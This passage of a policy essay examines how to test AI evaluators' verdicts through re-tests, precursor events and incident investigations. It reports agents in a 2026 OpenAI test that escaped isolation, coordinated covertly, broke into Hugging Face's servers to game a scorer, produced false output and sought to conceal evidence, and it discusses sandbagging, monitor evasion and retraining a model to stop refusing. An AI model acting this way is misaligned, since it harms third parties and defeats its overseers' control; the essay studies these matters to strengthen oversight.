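An evaluator with $5m in assets could not pay even the smallest of these penalties. With *r* at 0.15, the prospect of losing $5m justifies only $60,000 of extra checking. A bond guarantees that the money is there when a re-test finds a miss, and the interest it earns makes up for the weaker deterrent effect of a delayed penalty. Without interest, at a discount rate of 8%, losing $83m in three years would deter an evaluator only as much as losing $66m today. A careful evaluator would still forfeit an average of $0.25m (0.02 × 0.15 × $83m), which its fees would have to cover.

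Such a scheme would seldom catch anyone. Two of the 83 cleared models in the earlier example were dangerous, and with *r* at 0.15, the re-tests have a 72% chance of exposing neither. The scheme deters careless work because evaluators don't know which verdicts the body will select for re-testing, but telling a good evaluator from a bad one would take many years of results.

The re-test team also needs a reason to try hard, since nobody can see a danger that it misses too. The body can pay a bonus for each danger the team finds, because other people can check the finding. It would also have to pay for searches that find nothing, or the re-testers would earn too little to live on once careful evaluators left few dangers to find.

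### How far first tests fall short

Re-tests catch mistakes only if later methods bring out abilities that the first test missed. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute, cites research in which better elicitation improved models by the same amount as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

In 2024, when models were much weaker, METR tried to measure the gap on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server. GPT-4 completed 5% of them before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, and the June 2023 version completed 30% with the same simple tools. METR then improved the prompts and tools and had a second model choose the best of eight actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to dramatically improve a model's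 performance once its developer has trained it competently to act on its own. However, METR had tried only a few techniques and did not have full access to the model.

METR's agents stopped improving before they had used 500,000 tokens (the words or fragments of words that a model reads and writes) on a task. Newer models can make use of far more, so re-tests with higher limits may find abilities that earlier tests missed. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, run with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Some re-tests are cheap: an attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600.

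McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the comparison to mathematics, medicine, software and general expert knowledge. They let models use ten to a thousand times the usual number of tokens and submit answers repeatedly. Scores on several benchmarks kept rising well past the usual limits, and newer models generally reached higher scores at the large budgets. A test with a fixed limit may therefore understate the abilities of each new generation by more than the last. In some trials, the models were told whether each answer was right. A hacker gets that kind of feedback quickly, but someone trying to grow a virus might wait weeks for it.

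A model's test results also depend on its scaffold, or harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its memory. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on the same assistant tasks. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points excluding runs spoiled by a software fault, or by 14 points counting those runs as failures. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only 6 points. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. One scaffold had slightly different tools, which may account for part of the gaps.

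More recent examples are larger. OpenAI roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games, by changing two settings. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning from turn to turn, and the other condensed old messages instead of deleting them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the benchmark's makers got 62.7% from GPT-6 Astra with their standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. The better score also cost less, $18,817 against $26,098. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can help with weapons, but an evaluator who had used only the standard harness would have badly underrated the model.

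### OpenAI's attempt to find the ceiling of gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out what later users might be able to make it do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing. They trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then trained separate versions to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking.

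On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained one beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The extra training barely improved its hacking, and without hints it failed every exercise in a simulated network. OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability, the level at which a model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a later team might do better.

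METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI adopted. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days, and a nondisclosure agreement gave it the right to approve METR's report. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the report's conclusions. METR also asked what results would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them.

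Anyone can keep a copy of gpt-oss, so it is an ideal model to re-test. But a team that elicited a new ability could not show that OpenAI's verdict was wrong without knowing the thresholds behind that verdict. A re-test scheme must therefore require evaluators to record their thresholds at the start.

### Re-measuring older models

A score can also change because the test has changed. METR estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. In January METR (2026) published new estimates for 14 older models, using more tasks and different software:

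| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |

METR attributes most of the changes to the new set of tasks and to chance, and nearly all the new estimates fall within the old margins of error. The first row alone therefore doesn't show that the original testers missed a third of GPT-5's ability. In March METR (2026) described a mistake in its statistical analysis. Correcting it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, although the models' answers had not changed. The re-test team should therefore repeat the original test first. If it then changes only the elicitation, not the tasks or scoring, it can attribute any large improvement to the elicitation.

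*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested evaluators' methods retrospectively. AI judges compared how different models had solved easy problems, then predicted how the newer models would do on hard ones. The judges could use only models from the previous six months for reference. In mathematics in early 2025, they did well on three ordinary models (average squared error 0.24) but greatly underrated five of the first reasoning models (6.20). Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, but hiding this reasoning from the judges reduced the larger error by only about half.

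The study shows that a method can work on one generation of models and fail on the next, as methods that worked for corporate bonds failed on CDOs. Re-testing stored models in late 2024 would have given little warning, because nearly all of them were of the older kind. The study tested predictions from transcripts, so it does not show that better prompting would have revealed more.

### A model of bias and delay

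Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how far tests lag behind the truth. It places a model's dangerous abilities on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples. Let *y* be the true level of danger and *ŷ* the highest level that the tests detect. The tests can miss dangers but never raise a false alarm, so *ŷ* cannot exceed *y*. If the tests have the same detection rate, *k*, all along the scale, the chance that they detect nothing above a level *x* is

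P(*ŷ* ≤ *x*) = exp(−*k*(*y* − *x*))

The estimate then falls below the true value by about 1/*k* on average, which is its bias. The chance of missing a model whose true value *y* has passed a danger threshold *y\** is exp(−*k*(*y* − *y\**)), so a model just past the threshold is easy to miss.

Suppose the threshold is level 5 and new models become more dangerous by one level a year. If *k* is 2, evaluators notice that models have crossed the threshold half a year late on average. If *k* is 0.5, they notice about a year and a half late, and there is an 8% chance that they still haven't noticed when models reach level 10. If they also have few tests for dangers above level 6, so that *k* drops to 0.1 there, that chance rises to about 40%.

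The same formula gives a rough estimate of what a re-test would find. If a stored model is at level 6, a first test with *k* at 0.5 has a 61% chance of missing that it is past the threshold. A re-test with *k* at 2 would miss this only 14% of the time, so it would expose 86% of such mistakes. If the model is only at level 5.2, the same re-test would expose just 33%. Re-tests are therefore better at catching mistakes about models well past the threshold than about those just past it, which is what a penalty scheme needs. These figures assume that the re-test is independent of the first test, and a team with the same blind spots would find fewer mistakes.

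Bova and colleagues accept that their assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly and that *k* is hard to estimate for real tests. They also doubt that testing after release will correct mistakes quickly, because evaluators will be busy preparing for the next model. A re-testing body with its own staff and budget would face less of that pressure.

### Lower bounds and newly taught skills

A re-test that finds nothing does not prove the first evaluator right, because its result is only another lower bound on what the model can do. The assumption that a re-test finds half of the real misses is a guess. Re-tests of stored models alone cannot confirm it, but trying the same methods on models with deliberately hidden capabilities could help.

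A re-test that seems to find a dangerous capability can also mislead. METR changed or removed some of its tasks because models could cheat on them or because the scoring was wrong. More fundamentally, a re-test that involves further training may teach the model a skill it did not have. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that even GPT-2 could probably be trained to misbehave only when its prompt contains a particular date. If an evaluator had said that GPT-2 did not do this, training it to do so would not show that the evaluator was wrong.

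The gpt-oss results show how hard it is to tell whether a model improved because it stopped refusing or because it became more skilled. Wallace and colleagues say both contributed to the model's gains in biology. They had trained it on laboratory protocols with deliberate errors, much like those in one of the tests.

A training run that makes a stored model dangerous refutes an earlier verdict on misuse if it took no more effort than the verdict assumed attackers could make. This holds whether the training revealed a skill or taught it, since a criminal can use the skill either way. If the verdict on an open-weight model covers attackers with $5m to spend, a $1m training run that makes the model dangerous refutes it. If people can use the model only through the developer's website and cannot retrain it, the same result matters only if someone steals the weights.

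If re-testers train a stored model and want to judge whether it already had a skill, they need a control. They could give the same training to another model that clearly lacks the skill. If that model learns it just as fast, the training probably taught the stored model the skill. If the stored model needs only a few examples and the other needs thousands, the stored model probably had the skill already.

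### Judging old work by new methods

It would be unfair to take an evaluator's bond for not using a technique that nobody had invented, but fair to take it for cutting off the model's instructions by mistake. METR's guidelines offer a useful distinction between spurious and real failures. A failure is spurious if it has little to do with the model's underlying ability and is easy to fix, as when a model refuses on ethical grounds or submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left. It is real if there is no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. An evaluator should have dealt with the spurious failures during the original evaluation.

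The re-test team could therefore work in two stages. In the first, it would use only methods available to the evaluator on the date of the verdict. If it found a danger the evaluator had missed, the evaluator would lose its bond. In the second, it would use every method invented since. Finding a danger at that stage would overturn the verdict, and the developer might have to restrict the model, but the evaluator would keep its bond.

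This rule need not weaken the incentive. In the audit example, the careful evaluator uses the methods available at the time to avoid eight in ten of the careless one's misses. The re-test team can look for those misses by doing what a careful evaluator would have done, and it might find nine in ten of them. If it re-tests 30% of verdicts, *r* for these avoidable misses is 0.27 and the break-even penalty is $46m instead of $83m, while the careful evaluator pays no penalty. But the team has to do the careful work itself, which at $1m per re-test adds $0.3m to the average cost of a verdict.

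People will argue about what was available to the original evaluator. A developer may have had better tools than it shared, or may have given the evaluator a week and no chance to retrain the model. An evaluator in that position can protect itself by stating these limits and restricting its verdict to what it could test. People who know that a model turned out to be dangerous tend to think the danger was obvious all along, so reviewers should grade the original work before they learn the result of the re-test.

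Re-testing is impossible without good records, and researchers often keep poor ones. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of academic papers that evaluate language models. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. Of those on reasoning models, only 21.2% made clear whether reasoning was switched on. Professional evaluators may do better, but a re-test scheme would have to require these details, along with the exact model version, the scaffold and the token limit.

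### What people can extract and what deployment may unlock

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most people could get out of a model by prompting it, giving it tools or retraining it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the worst the model might do by itself if something it encounters in deployment triggers dangerous behaviour.

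Re-tests suit the first purpose. The testers stand in for attackers, so one can compare their skill, numbers and budget with those of likely attackers. In Redwood's example, 100 full-time contractors probably outmatch all the lone terrorists who might use a model. The contractors don't outmatch everyone who works on open-source AI, but they can read the same published research as the terrorists. As methods improve, the developer can run the tests again. Redwood adds the condition that the model must stay secure on the developer's servers. Once someone has stolen or downloaded a copy, the developer can still discover a new danger but cannot withdraw the model.

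More skilled testers help less with the second purpose, because the model itself may be the obstacle. A model might sandbag, meaning it deliberately does badly on a test. Retraining can remove sandbagging if the model also sandbags on the training tasks. But a developer might have ten dangerous tasks, train the model on five and test it on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one task in the second group, such as secretly cooperating with other AI systems, the training may not remove the sandbagging. A re-test with the same split could miss it again, so the new team should at least vary which tasks it uses for training.

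Propensity verdicts are even harder to re-test, because how a model tends to act depends on its instructions, its tools, the other software it works with and what its users ask for. A developer that stores the weights may still lose all of these. A model from 2026 that reads web pages from 2029 might also infer that it is being tested and become more cautious, as models did in Transluce's experiment.

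With stored records of real use, a re-test team could restore the model to the middle of an old task, with the original messages and tools, and run it from there many times. This would show how often the model misbehaves in situations that actually arose, but not in rare ones that never did. It would also require developers to keep users' private conversations for years.

### Missing weights and late results

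METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and very old models such as GPT-3 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. METR also left out models that were too weak to affect the trend.

Storing a model is cheap. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. The developer also has to preserve the software that runs the model and protect the copy from theft. A body that stored every developer's models would be an attractive target for thieves, so it may be safer for developers to keep their own. They could give the body a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights on the day of the verdict, and the re-test team could later use it to confirm that it had received the same model.

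A developer that expects lawsuits has a reason to get rid of the stored model. The evaluator should not forfeit its bond if that happens, because it does not control the weights. A penalty on the developer for failing to hand over a model would work better, provided that the penalty is worse for the developer than an embarrassing re-test would be.

The harm may also come before the re-test. An early re-test can still protect the public, but its methods will be hardly better than the first evaluator's. A later one can use much better methods, but millions of people may have used the model by then. The body could select some verdicts for re-testing after three months and others after two years, which would at least give the evaluator reason to worry about both early and late re-tests. If a re-test finds a danger, a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall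 an open-weight model. For open-weight models, the most useful second test is therefore one that a different team carries out before release.

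## Near misses and other precursor events

Evidence about a model can come from unplanned events as well as planned re-tests. When an event goes part of the way to a catastrophe and stops, safety engineers call it a precursor event or, more loosely, a near miss. Precursors are more common than catastrophes, so they could show much sooner whether an evaluator judged a risk correctly. American nuclear regulators have used them for this purpose since 1979.

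### How the nuclear programme scores an event

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's commercial reactors. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme a few months after part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The programme's first major report came out in June 1982 and covered events from 1969 to 1979, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

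NRC staff use a model of what has to fail at a plant before the core is damaged. After an event, they enter the failures that occurred, assign probabilities to the other possible failures, and calculate how likely core damage was. For an event that could have started an accident, such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given that event and any failures that followed. For equipment that was broken or unavailable, they instead calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage over that period.

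Suppose a plant normally has a 1 in 50,000 chance of core damage per year, and a 1 in 5,000 chance per year while a certain pump is broken. If the pump is broken for a tenth of a year, the chance of core damage increases by 0.1 × (0.0002 − 0.00002), or 18 in a million. The NRC calls such a fault a precursor if the increase is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The broken pump would be a precursor, but not a significant one.

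Counting precursors can test a risk estimate when waiting for catastrophes would take too long. Take again the evaluator who puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100, and suppose that every catastrophe begins with a precursor and that 1% of precursors end in catastrophe. The evaluator should then expect one precursor every ten years, while the true rate is one a year. Five precursors in five years would favour the 1 in 100 figure by about 1,100 to one. A little over three years without a precursor would favour the 1 in 1,000 figure by twenty to one, but it would take about 330 years without a catastrophe to provide equally strong evidence.

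### Davis-Besse and Browns Ferry

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through more than 15 cm of steel, and only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick was holding back the pressurised water inside. If the lining had burst, two other faults could have let debris clog the screen through which the plant recirculates cooling water and damage the emergency pumps.

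The NRC estimated that these faults together had raised the chance of core damage over a year by about 6 in 1,000, six times the threshold for a significant precursor. Such a figure comes from multiplying the chances of the remaining steps. For example, a 2% chance that the lining burst during the year and a 30% chance that cooling then failed would give 0.6%. (This split is invented to show the arithmetic.)

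The discovery also embarrassed the regulator. In late 2001, NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year because similar reactors had developed cracks, but the NRC then agreed to let it run until 16 February. The hole showed that the plant had been in much worse condition than the NRC supposed, so the mistake came to light without anyone being hurt.

The probability assigned to a precursor event can depend heavily on the analyst's judgment. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled much of the equipment that cools the core, and workers prevented damage with improvised repairs. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* points out that no rule required the plant to keep the necessary spares in its warehouse, and that the backup pumps and power supplies had undergone less testing than safety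 equipment. In 1982 the NRC put the chance of core damage at 39% if another fire disabled as much. An analyst who thought only the repairs could save the core would put it at 10% if they gave the repairs a 90% chance of working, and at 50% if they gave them an even chance.

The models also include only the failures that someone has thought of. They can be inaccurate when one failure makes another more likely, as a burst lining at Davis-Besse would have made a clogged screen more likely. Rating agencies made a similar mistake about mortgage defaults. The programme's own report on events of 1980 and 1981 has separate sections on why its method might give figures too low or too high.

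These doubts matter less for the programme's main purpose, tracking the combined risk from all plants over time, because an error that affects every year equally does not hide a trend. One NRC summary lists 138 precursors in a decade and gives Davis-Besse as the most recent significant one. But the NRC has an interest in that result, because it judges its own performance partly by a goal of zero significant precursors a year, and its own staff calculate the scores.

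### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with many of the usual safeguards off. The agents, separate running copies of the models, were supposed to work alone and without internet access. They found ways to message each other and reach the internet. Then, while looking for ways to pass the test, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to do this. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

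In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, also took part. The dates below come from OpenAI's account and from Axios:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet |
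| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff on call decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
| 11 July | Agents are inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
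| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in it |

About eight weeks passed between the first signs and the discovery of what the agents had done. The people who led the response on 5 July did not know about the message board, although another team had seen it in May. OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

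Even the final connection depended on an exchange between OpenAI and Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

### What the investigators could examine

METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The motive that appeared most often in the agents' reasoning was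 to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

Nearly all of this evidence came from the week of 7 to 13 July. The agreement with OpenAI excluded events before and after that week, the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit.

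METR and Redwood could not run the main model either. According to the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model and barred its own researchers from using it. One reader there argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it. METR and Redwood took no payment, and their findings are unflattering to OpenAI, but the company decided which questions they could answer.

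### Which earlier verdicts did the incident refute?

On 26 June, one day before the alert that staff dismissed, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had tried to measure the model's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended mostly on how METR counted these attempts:

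| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these estimates reliable. It concluded from other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI that the model could not fully automate AI research. The incident doesn't refute that conclusion, because breaking into computers is a different ability and GPT-5.6 Sol did little of the work. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

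A second conclusion in the same evaluation has held up less well. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was easy to see and that OpenAI had reported incidents of its own, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. Yet by then an OpenAI team had already seen the agents' messages and their internet access without stopping them. OpenAI's monitoring software could probably have recognised the behaviour, so METR's mistake may have been to overestimate how widely OpenAI used it. METR also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

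For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their best internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored those models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially in the coming months.

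The July incident fits that forecast fairly well. Humans had started the agents, but for days they did not know what the agents were doing together. The incident is weak evidence about METR's accuracy, though, because "plausibly could" would also have been compatible with a summer without such an incident. The incident also involved different models, since OpenAI began training the main one only in May or June.

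The assessment covered whole companies rather than single models, so it came closer to covering the kind of danger that appeared in July than the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation did. But its independence was limited, because any company could have withdrawn without the public being told, and each could remove confidential information about itself. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to its conclusions.

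The incident most clearly showed that two of OpenAI's own judgments were wrong. The company had tested and approved the isolated environment from which the agents escaped, and its staff had decided on 27 June that the test could safely continue. METR's published list of evaluations includes no comparable outside verdict on the main model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it wants to place its own staff inside developers, but the dates support it.

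Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts took the break-in as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached "critical" ability in cybersecurity. The break-in could refute a lower capability rating if that rating covered the same model with the same freedom. A verdict on how the public version tends to behave would be much harder to refute this way, because the software and instructions OpenAI uses for ChatGPT could, it later found, reduce the models' tendency to compromise its infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The test was also unusual in that 198 of its 898 tasks had never yielded a correct answer, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

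### From an AI precursor to a catastrophe

Nobody can yet give the July break-in at Hugging Face a score like the one the NRC gave Davis-Besse. Reactor analysts have plant diagrams and long records of how often pumps and valves fail. To score the break-in, an analyst would need to know how likely agents with that much access are to cause a catastrophe, and there is no agreed model of the steps in between.

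The available scales rank incidents without attaching probabilities to them. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, placed three recent incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of the institute's loss-of-control scale. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) plots incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and by what it did to avoid detection. These scales help people compare incidents, but a regulator can't use them to judge whether ten incidents at one level are as worrying as a single incident at the next.

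Without that link, a count of precursors is little help in checking a risk estimate. In the earlier example, five precursors in five years strongly favoured a yearly risk of 1 in 100, assuming that 1% of precursors end in catastrophe. If only 0.1% do, the same five precursors favour the optimistic evaluator's estimate of 1 in 1,000.

People can also disagree about whether an event was a precursor to anything. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, researchers who have looked closely at alarming behaviour by models have mostly found harmless explanations. Even if the July agents were only trying to cheat in a test, a company whose servers they entered still suffered a break-in, and agents with a more dangerous aim could use the same abilities. One of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

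### Luck and voluntary reporting

METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by leaving test environments, inventing results or hiding what they had done. July's break-in was therefore not entirely new, but the report's count does not show how often such incidents happen. The NRC can calculate rates for reactor events because it knows how many reactors are running and for how long, and operators must report specified kinds of event within 60 days. The 44 incidents are only those that someone noticed and a company was willing to share, from an unknown number of agent runs.

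A deliberate search can find much more. *The perilous state of frontier AI* describes a review of 141,006 earlier evaluation runs that uncovered three incidents in which Claude models had reached other organisations' working systems. Checking a random 1,000 of those runs would have had only about a 2% chance of finding any of the three. Before the review, an outsider counting known incidents would have counted none of them.

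The law did not clearly oblige OpenAI to tell a regulator what had happened. California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and define them the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to produce it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

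Arnold and Llerena wrote before the August investigation, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The investigators found that agents had deliberately produced false output in more than 7% of the transcripts, though the cases they saw were easily noticed trials and the agents rarely seemed intent on deceiving people. This finding somewhat strengthens the case for deception, but the condition about catastrophic risk remains the hardest to meet because it requires a link between precursor and catastrophe that nobody can calculate. A developer can therefore argue that almost any near miss falls outside the law.

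European rules may leave a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that they may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the work in the breach. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour and failed safeguards before anyone is harmed, even if the model is not public. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, likewise count events that could have caused harm as incidents.

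Stricter rules could backfire if they punish the companies that look hardest for dangers. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty to report whatever a risk assessment finds will tempt companies to assess less, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for the assessment. They suggest letting companies submit anonymous, combined reports of less urgent events. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked Congress to make developers disclose their incident logs to third parties (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Two senators also plan a bill with civil and criminal penalties for developers whose agents hack others. Such penalties would give developers more reason to prevent these incidents, but also to keep quiet about any that nobody else has noticed.

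### When visible misbehaviour disappears

A fall in precursor events at nuclear plants is usually good news, because plant equipment does not learn to hide its faults. A fall in AI incidents is harder to interpret, because developers train models partly on the behaviour they observe, and this training might remove a dangerous tendency or only the signs by which people recognise it.

Suppose a developer's monitors catch all 50 incidents that occur in a month. The developer then changes its training, and the monitors catch 5 a month. If they still catch everything, misbehaviour has fallen by 90%. But they would also catch 5 if the agents misbehaved as often as before and evaded the monitors nine times in ten. The developer cannot work out the share of incidents its monitors catch from the incidents it sees. That share plays the same role as the chance of detection in the study of Andersen's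 former clients.

In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had reported cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR credited the company with not training its models to make their written reasoning look better. Such training would add to the pressure to conceal. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR now asks developers whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

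OpenAI's response to the July incident could produce either result. The company found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment. It now rewards models for reporting that a task is impossible or stopping safely, which addresses a likely cause. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment tests show only that models have been trained to pass those tests. The same doubt applies to a good incident record and to other indirect measures of harm.

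Outsiders can at least test the monitors. METR's *Updates* describes a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. If monitors miss many deliberate attempts to get past them, a low count of real incidents is weak evidence that few occurred.

### Independent investigations

On 28 July METR proposed that developers keep systematic records of incidents and let independent investigators examine the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would ask which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the training and judge whether the developer's remedy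 would remove that cause.

METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, reconstruct the incident, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take weeks or months. A month later, METR and Redwood had received transcripts and spoken with staff but could not run the main model. They could therefore describe what the agents did in one week, but not test what they would have done if, say, the stolen data had been more valuable.

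OpenAI chose to cooperate, but another developer might refuse. Alabama's attorney general has sent the company a subpoena, which can compel evidence, but Arnold and Llerena argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. In an article that Common Dreams quotes, they compare the incident to a plane crash, though a less severe one. They call for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in specialists such as METR.

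The usual model for such a body is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents in the United States. It can demand evidence, but it cannot make rules or impose fines, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. These limits make people more willing to cooperate. An AI equivalent would probably do more to reveal mistakes than to punish them, so it would raise *r* without adding much to what an evaluator loses when a mistake is exposed.

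Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that the Board could criticise government safety regulators. Separating investigators from evaluators would matter for AI too. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and helped investigate an incident involving the model in August, but the terms of its August work did not include checking whether the June evaluation had missed anything.

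## Surrogate endpoints: measurable stand-ins for harm

A surrogate endpoint is a quantity that researchers deliberately measure in every case in place of the outcome they care about. One example is a model's score on a standard set of hacking tasks, which researchers can get for any model they test, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Precursor events, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, happen by accident, so researchers can't count on having one for a particular model.

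Medicine has relied on surrogates for decades because measuring a patient's blood pressure is quicker than waiting to see whether they have a heart attack. Some surrogates turned out to be badly misleading.

### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed what became the standard statistical definition. A quantity is a surrogate if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. Suppose the outcome is death. Let *λ*(*t*) be the death rate at time *t* among patients still alive, *S* the history of the surrogate up to then, and *x* the treatment. The two main conditions are:

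1. *λ*(*t* | *S*, *x*) = *λ*(*t* | *S*)
2. *λ*(*t* | *S*) ≠ *λ*(*t*)

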